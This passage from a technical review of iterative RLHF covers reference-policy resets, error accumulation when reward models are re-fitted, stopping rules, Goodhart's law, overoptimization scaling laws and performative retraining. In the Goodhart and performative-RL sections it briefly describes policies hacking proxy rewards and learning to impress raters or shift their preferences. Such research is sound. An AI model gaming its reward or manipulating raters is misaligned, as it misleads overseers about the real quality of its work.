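Updating the reference often could also do harm. With a hard update every 64 steps, the 2.8-billion-parameter model lost 51% of its dialogue comparisons with ordinary DPO and won 30%. With an update every 512 steps, it won 42% and lost 34%. The Llama model did best with an interval of 32 steps, but intervals shorter than 16 steps made training unstable.

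Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest an explanation. DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answers, so probability must move to answers outside the data. As the policy moves away from the reference, the curvature of the training loss also shrinks, which may make this shift hard to reverse. Resetting the reference restores the curvature.

The researchers tested the idea on a toy problem with nine possible sequences, only two of which appeared in the comparison data. DPO raised the probability of sequences outside the data, and TR-DPO lowered it. In the dialogue experiment, at equal KL divergence from the starting model, TR-DPO left more probability than DPO on both the preferred and the rejected answers. This is consistent with less probability moving to answers outside the data, although the researchers could not measure that probability directly.

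TR-DPO tests only half of the scheme, because it moves the reference but never collects labels for the new policy's answers. Its gains therefore can't come from fresher information about the true objective. They also depend on GPT-4's judgment, which may not match people's.

A later experiment measured the true objective more directly, using a large "gold" reward model to stand in for it. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained four models to summarize Reddit posts. The gold model supplied the comparisons for fitting a proxy, which stayed fixed throughout training. The table gives the share of each policy's summaries that the gold model preferred to a reference summary.

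| Model | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1B parameters | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8B | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

TR-DPO made little difference here, but resets helped GRPO considerably in three of the four models. Ackermann and colleagues also derived the rule that k rounds at λ equal one round at λ/k. They compared a run with resets at λ = 0.3 to a run with a fixed reference at λ = 0.06. After 1,200 steps, the point at which the rule predicts similar results, the two runs had similar proxy scores, but the run with resets had a much higher gold score.

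No constant λ matched the resets on the smallest Pythia model. The researchers also tried keeping the reference fixed and dividing λ by the current round number, in which case the exact solutions should be the same as with resets. Dividing λ this way helped, but less than resets did.

The researchers attribute the difference to the path that training takes. In each round the score rises quickly and then levels off. If training continues after that, the policy tends to settle where small changes to its parameters barely affect the score, and the proxy is more accurate for the answers the policy gives there. The next round's penalty then keeps the policy near this region. If they are right, the benefit comes from long rounds. Consistent with this, more steps between resets generally gave better results in the experiments. The researchers settled on 200 steps per round because 400 took too much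 computation, but even 200 steps move the policy considerably further than one of the loop's small steps is meant to.

The benefit of resets also did not carry over reliably to a broader set of instructions, where GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the comparisons and judged the results. The largest model tested won 49.2% of comparisons when trained with resets and 52.8% when trained with an ordinary KL penalty.

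### Resets in long training runs

Developers also reset the reference because the KL penalty can dominate the objective as the policy moves away from a fixed reference, leaving little room for further learning. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, encountered this at NVIDIA while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, coding and other tasks whose answers a program can check. When progress stalled or validation scores fell, they reset the reference to a recent policy and cleared the optimizer's stored state.

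When the team continued the first of its eight runs without a reset, scores on programming problems dropped sharply. With a reset and no other change to the set-up, scores kept improving. Over the full programme, average accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 13.9 in coding. The resets account for an unknown part of this gain, because the team also added data, allowed longer answers and changed the reward between runs.

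One of the changes to the reward addressed a fault that resets had not prevented. In the third run, answers suddenly grew longer because the model had begun repeating itself and failing to stop. The team added a penalty for answers that did not end properly, and length fell modestly. Although the team used no learned reward model, they still had to correct the reward after seeing how the policy responded to it.

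Zhang's method is the extreme case of a moving reference. It has no separate reference model and measures the KL penalty from whichever recent version of the policy generated the answers. This is meant to handle delays in large training systems, where the version that generates an answer may be several updates behind the version being trained. The penalty handles that mismatch, but it provides no fixed point from which to limit the total shift.

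## Which errors does re-fitting remove, and which does it accumulate?

Every re-fitted reward model still scores the policy somewhat inaccurately. The harm from these errors over many rounds depends on whether they shrink as the steps get shorter and whether later labels correct them.

### How errors add up over rounds

Let ε_t be the most by which round t's proxy misjudges the average true value of either the old policy or the new one. (This is an error in score, unlike the step limit ε, which is a distance in nats.) Then

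true gain in round t ≥ predicted gain − 2ε_t

In the worst case, the proxy underrates the old policy by ε_t and overrates the new one by ε_t. If the proxy predicts a gain of 0.3 and ε_t is 0.1, the true gain is at least 0.3 − 2(0.1) = 0.1.

The bound follows from the earlier identity that the true gain equals the proxy gain minus the increase in overrating. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of this identity to analyse RLHF. A KL penalty adds no further error, because developers can compute it without labels.

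Adding up the rounds gives

J(π_k) − J(π₀) ≥ total predicted gain − 2(ε₁ + … + ε_k)

where J now stands for the true objective. If the developers kept one proxy throughout, its errors at the intermediate policies would cancel, and only those at the first and last policies would count. Re-fitting therefore replaces one error, at a policy that may be far from the training data, with k errors at policies close to it. This helps only if the errors shrink fast enough as the steps get shorter. The table shows the total error for a policy that moves 20 units altogether.

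| Error in a step of length s | 1 round | 10 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature that the proxy misses: s²/10 | 40 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Wrong slope: s/2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fixed error in every round: 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

If the proxy has the right slope and misses only the curvature, developers can make the total error as small as they like by taking short enough steps. A wrong slope adds the same total error however many rounds there are. If each round adds a fixed error, perhaps because each proxy is fitted on too few labels, the total grows with the number of rounds. These totals are worst cases, because independent errors partly cancel. A hundred random errors of about 0.1 typically add up to about 1, compared with a worst case of about 10.

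### When to stop

The bound guarantees progress only while the predicted gain exceeds 2ε_t. After that, a cautious developer would stop or collect more labels. In the earlier padding example, the first step has a predicted gain of 0.004, but the proxy overrates the new policy by 0.048, so a developer following this rule would not take even the first step.

Developers have to estimate ε_t. They could hold back some of the fresh comparisons and check the proxy against them, but this only measures how far the proxy disagrees with the labels. If the labels are wrong, the estimate will be too low.

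*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proves a related stopping rule for a single fixed proxy. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, and treats a reward function as a direction in the space of these frequencies. The rule needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop when the proxy score rises, per unit of distance moved, at less than sin θ times the steepest possible rate, which is half that rate when θ is 30 degrees. Until then, the policy's score cannot have fallen under any true reward within θ of the proxy.

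The geometry also explains why a constant error in direction can be harmless early in training and harmful later. The achievable frequencies form a solid with flat faces. Inside it, following the proxy raises the true reward as long as the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees. Each time the policy reaches a face, it can only move along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

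Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule on small simulated problems, such as finding a way across a grid. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule and in none with it. However, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the true angle is larger than θ, the rule may give no protection. The researchers suggest that an algorithm could use the same test to decide when it needs more information about the true reward. Developers could then use the rule to decide when to re-fit, but the researchers mostly leave this idea to future work.

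### A worked example

The following illustration uses invented numbers. A policy has one adjustable quantity y, such as the amount of detail in its answers, and the true value of an answer is

U(y) = y − y²/10

Adding detail increases U until y = 5, where U reaches its maximum of 2.5. Beyond y = 10, an answer is worse than one with no detail. The optimizer has no access to U. In each round it receives an estimate of U's slope at the current y and adds that estimate to y (a step size of 1). The true slope is 1 − y/5.

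| Slope that the optimizer follows | Final y | True value U |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted once at y = 0, followed for 20 rounds | 20 | −20 |
| Re-fitted every round, correct labels | 5 | 2.5 |
| Re-fitted every round, independent noise | Around 5 | 2.43 on average |
| Re-fitted every round, labels overvalue y by 1 per unit | 10 | 0 |
| Re-fitted every round, labels overvalue y by 2 per unit | 15 | −7.5 |

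The slope at y = 0 is 1, so an optimizer that never re-fits moves one unit in every round. After 20 rounds, its proxy predicts a total gain of 20, but the true value has fallen by 20. With re-fitting, the slope shrinks as y approaches 5, and each round covers a fifth of the remaining distance to 5.

The stopping rule loses a little of this gain. If the optimizer moved a full unit every round and re-fitted the slope each time, the straight line would overstate each gain by 0.1. The rule would stop the optimizer at y = 4, where the predicted gain has dropped to 0.2 and U is 2.4, which is 0.1 below the maximum.

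The noise in the third row has a standard deviation of 0.5 and is independent from round to round. It makes y vary around 5, typically by about 0.8, which causes an average loss of 0.07. The errors don't build up, because the effect of each one shrinks by a fifth in every later round. If the same random error recurred in every round, perhaps because the developers re-used one noisy batch of labels, y would settle at the wrong value and the average loss would be 0.63, nine times as large. A step size of 0.1 would cut the loss from independent noise to about 0.006, but the optimizer would need about ten times as many rounds of labels to bring y near 5.

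Labels that overvalue y by 1 per unit make the slope look 1 higher than it is, so it appears to reach zero at y = 10 instead of 5. Re-fitting then moves the optimizer toward y = 10, and extra labels only make it settle there more exactly. The stopping rule does not help if developers estimate ε_t from the same labels, because the proxy fits those labels. The loss grows with the square of the bias, so small biases do little damage. The loss is 0.1 for a bias of 0.2 per unit, 2.5 for a bias of 1, and 10 for a bias of 2.

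### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens: extremal, regressional, causal and adversarial.

In the extremal form, optimization pushes a system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The slope fitted once at y = 0 fails in this way. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the same mistake in machine learning, where a model leaves out terms that are small in the observed region but become important outside it. Re-fitting corrects the mistake because the new labels come from the new region.

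Reweighting old comparisons can supply part of the correction. When Ackermann and colleagues did this, their reward model became more accurate on the current policy's answers, and training reached a higher final reward than standard PPO, which stopped improving early.

The relationship between the proxy and the goal can also change abruptly at some boundary. Labels collected before the boundary can't be used to predict this change, but short steps limit how far the policy moves past the boundary before new labels are collected. Re-fitting fails altogether if the label source breaks down beyond the boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low when the wind exceeds its design speed. Taking more readings with the same instrument would repeat the error.

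The regressional form comes from noise. If a proxy equals the goal plus random error, choosing whatever scores highest also selects for favourable errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the regressional and extremal forms to that between interpolation and extrapolation. When the true values and the noise both follow a normal distribution, Gao and colleagues show that the real share of a proxy gain is

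variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of the gain the proxy predicts is real, so further optimization still helps. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the shortfall unavoidable with any inexact measure. In the worked example, this shortfall is the 0.07 that remains however many rounds the optimizer runs.

Noise is not always this mild. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that optimizing a measure can become useless or even harmful if the distribution of its errors has a long enough tail, meaning that very large errors occur often enough.

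In the causal form, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. In an example from Gao and colleagues, informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and the policy then produces longer answers that are no more informative. Re-fitting can correct this if raters mark such answers down, because the new data will no longer link length to quality. If raters are impressed by length, they will overrate long answers, as in the last two rows of the table.

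The adversarial form involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant call one version the cobra effect, after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. The agent raises the measure by changing something the designers had never seen vary. In the worked example, a policy might learn to impress raters more effectively, so that the overvaluation grew by 0.1 per unit every round. The point where y settles would then move 0.5 further away each round, and y would never stop rising. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for adversarial strategies, and warned that their results might not hold for models capable of them.

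### A scaling law for several rounds

Those results include a formula for how the true objective changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments, the score from the gold reward model, set to zero at the start, closely followed

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The constant a sets the initial rate of improvement, and b sets how quickly that rate falls with distance. The paper links regressional errors to a, because noise makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, and attributes b mostly to extremal errors. Larger reward models had a smaller b but almost the same a.

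They then extended the formula to k rounds, with fresh labels and a new reward model in each. If each round covers a distance of d/k and gains R(d/k), the total after k rounds is

R_k(d) = k · R(d/k) = d(a − b log d + b log k)

k rounds add b · d · log k compared with a single round over the same distance. The term a · d stays the same, so on this account re-fitting does not affect regressional errors.

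The single-round curve peaks where its slope, a − b − b log d, is zero. This happens at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the score is b · d. With k rounds, the peak is k times further out and k times higher. For illustration, take a = 1 and b = 0.25:

| Total distance d | Score, one round | Score, four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | **5.0** | 12.0 |
| 40 | 3.1 | 17.0 |
| 80 | −7.6 | **20.1** |
| 160 | −43.0 | 12.4 |
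| 320 | −141.5 | −30.6 |

One round peaks at 5.0 when d is 20, and four rounds peak at about 20 when d is 80. In KL terms, the peak moves from about 400 nats to about 6,400, but it does not disappear. Each round has its own peak at a distance of 20, and a policy that goes further than that in every round loses part of what it gained. Beyond a total distance of about 218, it is worse than the starting policy.

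The extension rests on two assumptions:

- **The constants a and b are the same in every round.** Each round therefore offers as much room for improvement as the first. In the worked example the gains run out at y = 5, and in simulated rounds by Wolf and colleagues they levelled off after about three.
- **Distances add up across rounds.** This holds when all the steps go in the same direction. If they were orthogonal, four rounds would reach the same peak score at a total distance of 40 instead of 80.

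The experiments also leave out errors in the labels. The gold model both labels the answers and measures the result, so a mistaken preference in the labels would count as part of the true objective. The formula therefore does not cover cases like the last two rows of the worked example.

### Does the law hold for very short rounds?

The formula's slope is infinite at d = 0, so it predicts implausibly large gains from dividing the distance into very short rounds. With the same constants and a total distance of 20, the predicted score is about 40 for a thousand rounds, and it rises without limit as rounds are added. Gao and colleagues say that the single-round formula probably does not hold near the starting point. They expect the extension to fail when rounds become too short, but did not determine the minimum length. The loop's small steps may well be shorter than that minimum, since a step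 of 0.1 nats has a d of only 0.32.

A quadratic in d fits some data about as well as Gao and colleagues' formula and gives a more modest prediction. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score. Performance again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Gao and colleagues' formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but the quadratic in d did about as well.

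A quadratic such as d(0.5 − 0.0125d) also peaks at 5 when d is 20. If every round starts afresh, four rounds again peak at 20, at a total distance of 80. But a thousand rounds over a total distance of 20 score just under 10, instead of 40. So the k-fold peak follows from assuming that every round starts afresh, whichever formula is right, but the benefit of very short rounds depends heavily on the formula.

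### How far can the labels take the policy?

Shorter rounds also leave fewer labels per round, unless developers pay for more. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not improve it. If developers needed 2,000 fresh comparisons to fit each reward model, 100 rounds would require 200,000.

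Pooling the labels from all rounds avoids this problem. Xiong and colleagues prove that an algorithm that pools labels and keeps the reference policy fixed can come within any chosen tolerance of the best policy for the KL-penalized objective. Halving the tolerance takes about four times as many labels. The number of rounds needed grows only slightly faster than the number of features in the reward model.

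Errors do not accumulate here because each comparison also provides information about other answers with similar features. As the data is pooled, the reward model can be very uncertain about new answers only a limited number of times. The proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that labels follow this reward apart from random noise, so the guarantee would not cover labels with a consistent bias. It also requires one of the two answers in each comparison to come from a policy chosen to explore where the reward model is uncertain.

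Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how far a single batch of labels can take a policy. In their model, the true values of answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the gain over the starting policy is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), increasing it further cannot raise the limit on the gain. If p is 1, 30,000 comparisons put this threshold at 11 nats and limit the gain to at most 4.7σ. With 300,000 comparisons, the threshold is 13.3 nats and the gain is at most 5.2σ.

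Experiments testing this pattern used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The predicted dependence on the number of comparisons accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and direct reweighting of sampled answers. Reinforcement learning typically needs a much larger KL divergence for the same improvement, so these distances do not carry over directly to PPO.

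The limit applies when developers choose which answers to compare before they have any labels reflecting the true reward. In the loop, earlier labels have already changed the policy that produces the answers for later comparisons, so the limit does not cap the total gain over several rounds. Labels that would add little to one large batch may therefore help more in a later round, if they are correct.

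## Where does repeated retraining settle?

In the earlier worked example, the true value of an answer did not depend on which policy the developers used. In practice, a model often changes the data that its developers later use to retrain it. If a bank's model predicts that a customer will default on a loan, the bank may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. A traffic forecast can have the opposite effect, because drivers crowd onto the route it predicts will be clear. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory of such cases, and calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts.

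### Stable points

The theory describes the model's influence with a distribution map, D, where D(m) is the distribution of the data that appear once model m is in use. The map's sensitivity is the furthest this distribution can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure the movement by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. Ordinary machine learning assumes a sensitivity of zero.

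Repeated risk minimization is the theory's name for full retraining in every round. Developers deploy a model, collect the resulting data and choose the model with the lowest average loss on them:

m_{t+1} = argmin over m of E[loss(z; m)], with z drawn from D(m_t)

A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it already has the lowest loss on the data it brings about.

The loop of labelling, re-fitting and optimizing fits this description if m is the reward model and D(m) is the distribution of raters' comparisons between answers from the policy trained on m. A reward model is stable if it is the best fit to comparisons of its own policy's answers. The theory also requires the same model to produce the same distribution of data whenever developers deploy it. This holds if the reference policy is fixed, optimization is exact and the raters' preferences stay the same.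 With a moving reference, the policy also depends on all the earlier reward models, so the theory does not directly apply.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

q = sensitivity × smoothness / strong convexity < 1

Smoothness is the most the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. Strong convexity is the least the slope changes when the model moves by one unit, so it measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum.

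To see why the condition works, take two models one unit apart. The data they produce differ by at most the sensitivity, which changes the slope of the loss by at most sensitivity × smoothness. The minimum moves to where the slope is zero again, and strong convexity limits how far away that can be. After retraining, the two models are therefore at most q units apart. If one of them is the stable point, it stays there and the other moves closer in every round. With q at 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to about a thousandth of its initial value.

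Large neural networks do not satisfy strong convexity, so the theorem does not guarantee that their retraining converges. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. In their simplest example, a model predicts a single number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least 1/2, and 1 if it is lower. Retraining on an outcome of 0 gives a prediction of 0, which leads to an outcome of 1, so the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 indefinitely, each as far as possible from the outcome it produces. The best prediction is 1/2, but it is not stable, because it produces an outcome of 0 and retraining would then move the prediction to 0.

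### Smaller steps

In that example, small steps help. If each round moves the prediction only a tenth of the way to the latest outcome, the prediction eventually hovers around 1/2, and the squared error falls from 1 to about 1/4.

Small steps do not help with every kind of feedback. Suppose the outcome equals 1 + b × prediction, where b is the strength of the feedback, and the first prediction is 0. For squared error, q is the absolute value of b.

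| Feedback b | Full retraining | Moving a tenth of the way each round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Settles at 2 | Settles at 2, more slowly |
| −1.5 | Swings back and forth ever more widely | Settles at 0.4 |
| 1.5 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit, more slowly |

When feedback is negative, as with the traffic forecast, full retraining overshoots, but shorter steps prevent this. When positive feedback is stronger than 1, each increase in the prediction raises the outcome by even more, so steps of any length lead further from the stable point. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) proves more generally that gradient steps of a suitable size converge to the stable point if q is below 1. If q is 1 or more, no choice of step sizes reaches it for some problems.

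### Accurate models of bad situations

Retraining can converge to an undesirable result. Suppose that 5% of a bank's customers would default at ordinary interest rates, and that each percentage point of predicted risk raises their interest rates enough to add half a point to the default rate. If the model first predicts 5%, then 7.5% of customers default. Retraining raises the prediction to 7.5%, after which 8.75% default, and both rates converge to 10%. The prediction is then exactly right, so the bank sees no reason in its data to change it, even though half of the defaults would not have happened at ordinary interest rates.

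An optimal point is a model with the lowest loss on the data that it brings about:

argmin over m of E[loss(z; m)], with z drawn from D(m)

Here a change in m affects both the loss and the data, whereas retraining holds the data fixed in each round. In the bank example, the average squared error is 0.09 at the stable prediction of 10%. If the model predicted that nobody would default, 5% of customers would default and the error would be 0.05, the lowest possible with any single prediction.

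Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal points are close together when sensitivity is low, strong convexity is high and the loss changes slowly with the data. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove that without these conditions the only stable point can be the worst possible model, even when q is below 1 and retraining converges to it.

This version of their example adds numbers. A firm chooses an investment w between 0 and 1. Demand z then settles at 0.8w, and the firm earns wz − w²/2. At w = 1, demand is 0.8 and the firm earns 0.3, its maximum. But if it treats demand as fixed at 0.8, its best choice appears to be w = 0.8, which should earn 0.32. Once it cuts its investment, demand falls to 0.64 and it earns only 0.19. The firm cuts investment by another fifth in every later round, so its investment and earnings both shrink toward zero.

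The ratio test from numerical optimization would have stopped this in the first round, because the predicted gain was 0.02 and the actual change was a loss of about 0.11. Re-fitting alone does not reveal the mistake, because the firm measures demand correctly in every round.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data at a stable point never contradict the model. Developers can confirm that a model is stable using only the data it brings about. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that confirming a model is optimal would require comparing it with every other model, each on the data that model would bring about. In RLHF, raters' comparisons can show that a reward model fits its own policy's answers, but not whether a different policy,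 whose answers nobody has labelled, would do better.

An optimal point can be undesirable too. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between reducing the loss by learning, which fits the current data better, and by steering, which changes the data to make them easier to fit. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts the toss of a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time when the prediction is 50%, and each percentage point added to the prediction raises that chance by 0.3 points. The stable model predicts 64.3%, which is correct. The optimal model predicts 75%, although only 67.5% of tosses land heads. Its squared error is slightly lower (0.225 instead of 0.230) because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more predictable.

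### When the model's influence is strong

On a large platform, the model's influence may be far too strong for the convergence theorem. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can still settle if part of the outcome does not depend on the model. Suppose the average outcome for an item x is

α · f*(x) + β · f(x)

where f is the predictor in use, f* is the part of the outcome that the model does not affect (the stable signal), and α and β are the strengths of the signal and the feedback. In Hardt's example, the outcome is the time people spend watching a video. Its quality might be the signal, while the feedback arises because the platform displays videos with a high predicted watch time more prominently.

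Developers fit each new predictor by squared error, plus a penalty of δ · f(x)² that discourages large predictions. The best fit is

f_{t+1} = (α · f* + β · f_t) / (1 + δ)

Each new predictor is a weighted sum of the signal and the previous predictor. Each round multiplies the predictor's difference from the fixed point by β/(1 + δ), so retraining converges only if β is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. It then settles at α · f* / (1 + δ − β), which is proportional to the signal. Developers can therefore make retraining converge under positive feedback of any strength by choosing a large enough δ.

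In an example with two videos, where α = 1 and β = 1.5, video A has a signal of 2 minutes and video B has a signal of 1 minute. The first predictor wrongly predicts 0 minutes for A and 4 minutes for B.

| Round | A, no penalty | B, no penalty | A, δ = 1 | B, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 11.5 | 1.75 | 3.13 |
| 4 | 16.3 | 28.4 | 2.73 | 2.63 |
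| 10 | 227 | 344 | 3.77 | 2.11 |
| Eventually | No limit | No limit | 4 | 2 |

Without a penalty, both predictions grow without limit and B's undeserved lead keeps growing. With a penalty, A overtakes B in the fourth round, and the final predictions have the same two-to-one ratio as the signals. The predictions are still wrong, because people would watch the videos for 8 and 4 minutes, not the predicted 4 and 2. Hardt stresses that retraining preserves the ranking of items by the signal, but not the absolute numbers.

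The choice of penalty matters a great deal here. Suppose developers instead penalize distance from the previous predictor, using δ · (f − f_t)². The recursion becomes

f_{t+1} = (α · f* + (β + δ) · f_t) / (1 + δ)

This penalty shortens the steps, but if β is above 1, then (β + δ)/(1 + δ) is also above 1 for any δ, so the predictions still grow without limit.

A penalty on distance from the first predictor makes retraining converge, but the result still depends on the starting point. With δ at 1 in the example, A again settles at 4, but B settles at 10, permanently ahead of A. The penalty in the table avoids this because it pulls every item towards the same neutral value. A KL penalty with a fixed reference policy resembles the pull towards the first predictor, so it can stabilize the loop while preserving some of the starting policy's faults.

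If only the ranking matters, developers can rescale the predictor to a standard size after every round instead of adding a penalty. Hardt proves that this also recovers the direction of the signal under positive feedback of any strength, unless the first predictor points in exactly the opposite direction. When a click depends 90% on display ranking and 10% on quality, the bound on the remaining error shrinks by 10% per round, so it takes 22 rounds to fall by a factor of ten.

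These results assume that feedback is equally strong for all items. If it varies, each item's prediction settles at a different multiple of its signal. With δ at 1, feedback of 0.5 for video A and 1.8 for video B would lead to predictions of 1.3 and 5, which reverses the true ranking. Without a penalty, an item's stable prediction can have the opposite sign from its signal. Developers could estimate each item's feedback from three consecutive predictors and correct for it, but only if the signal and the feedback do not change between them.

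The stable signal is part of the measured outcome, and that outcome may not be what the designers want. A video's signal includes anything that keeps people watching regardless of its ranking, such as a cliffhanger. Similarly, if raters favour long answers whatever the reward model does, that preference is part of the signal, and retraining preserves it.

### Re-using data from earlier rounds

Developers can also retrain on data from several rounds instead of only the latest. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, call such methods affine risk minimizers. Each new model minimizes the loss on a weighted mixture of the data from earlier rounds, with weights that add up to 1. These methods have the same stable points as ordinary retraining, because a model that stays the same produces the same data in every round.

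Averaging the data from the last two rounds can change whether retraining reaches a stable point, and how fast. Ordinary retraining is guaranteed to converge only if a ratio similar to q is below 1. This ratio measures the model's sensitivity through its predictions instead of its parameters. Averaging raises the limit to about 1.155, under a somewhat stronger assumption about sensitivity.

The earlier table suggests that averaging outcomes across rounds can help when their errors partly cancel. With feedback of −1.5, full retraining swings ever more widely, but successive outcomes lie on opposite sides of the stable point. Training on the average of the last two brings the prediction to 0.4. With feedback of 1.5, the errors all lie on the same side, and the prediction still grows without limit.

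Khorsandi and colleagues simulated credit scoring with applicants who changed their features in response to the model, and measured how much the model's loss changed when the data shifted after each deployment. Training on two rounds of data instead of one nearly halved this change in the early rounds. Adding more rounds brought diminishing gains and took more time and memory. Under Perdomo and colleagues' assumptions, there are some problems where no mixture of data from different rounds can, in the long run, reduce the error to less than q/2 times its previous value per round. If q is 0.8, the best mixture for such a problem still leaves about 40% of the previous error after each round.

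Keeping all the old data can slow retraining down considerably. Hardt analyses language models that developers train on a mixture of fresh human text and text from the previous model. If a tenth of each round's data is fresh and developers discard the older data, the first model's error shrinks by a tenth per round and has almost vanished after 100 rounds. If they instead keep everything, starting from a pool as large as one round's additions, about 66% of that error would remain after 100 rounds, because each round's fresh text is a smaller share of the growing pool. This calculation applies to text that models imitate. Pooling raters' comparisons is different, because old comparisons can still correctly show which answers are better.

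### Policies that change their environment

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the theory from predictors, which are trained for accuracy, to policies, which are trained for high reward. In this setting, using a policy changes both the rewards and how one state leads to another. A stable policy earns the highest possible reward in the environment it produces, assuming that environment would stay the same if the policy changed.

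Their example has one state and two actions, a and b. When the policy chooses a with probability p, the reward is 0.5 − cp for a and 0.5 + cp for b, where c is a small positive number. With c at 0.2, a policy that chooses action a 25% of the time gets an average reward of 0.525 per step. Retraining drops a, because its reward is 0.45 and b's is 0.55. But b's advantage depends on the policy sometimes choosing a, so the average reward falls to 0.5 and stays there.

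Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if developers penalize the policy heavily enough for concentrating on a few states and actions. The required penalty grows with the environment's sensitivity and with 1/(1 − γ)⁴, where γ is the discount on future rewards. With one state, a discount of 0.9 and rewards that change by at most 0.01 per unit of change in the policy's behaviour, the penalty weight must exceed 2,400. If there are two actions, the penalty for always choosing one is then 60,000 higher than for choosing both equally often, while the total reward is at most 10 if the reward per step is at most 1. The guarantee therefore covers only policies that choose almost at random.

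Much weaker penalties worked in the researchers' simulations. One agent steered a figure across a grid while other agents could override its moves. The researchers retrained the first agent for 1,000 rounds. A penalty weight of 1 was enough unless the other agents responded too abruptly. With the response held fixed, retraining converged only when the penalty was strong enough. When the agent took a single gradient step per round instead of retraining fully, the process converged with small steps but diverged with large ones. Mandal (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, extends the convergence result to problems with an unlimited number of states, if a limited set of features describes them.

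The theory also bounds how much worse than the optimum the stable policy can be. This gap shrinks to zero as the environment becomes less sensitive, but for a given sensitivity it can remain however many rounds developers run. In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) propose an algorithm that tries slightly different policies, measures the reward each one earns after the environment has responded, and uses the differences to estimate which change would increase that reward. They prove that it comes within any chosen tolerance of the optimum if the regularization is strong enough relative to the environment's response.

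Developers would want that optimum only if the measured reward matched the true objective. When raters supply the reward, an algorithm that accounts for the policy's influence can also raise the score by changing what raters approve of. Repeated retraining does not optimize for such changes, because it treats the raters' preferences as fixed in each round, but it can still reinforce changes that the policy has caused by accident.

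## What happened when reward models were retrained between rounds?

Early evidence on re-fitting comes from Atari games, where the game's score can stand in for the true objective. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play nine games without access to the score. The agents first imitated human players. A labeller then compared pairs of clips of the agent's play, each about 1.7 seconds long, and the researchers fitted a reward model to these choices. Training cycled through improving the agent, labelling clips of its latest play and re-fitting the reward model on all the labels so far. In most runs the labeller was a program that judged clips by the game's true reward and supplied up to 6,800 labels.

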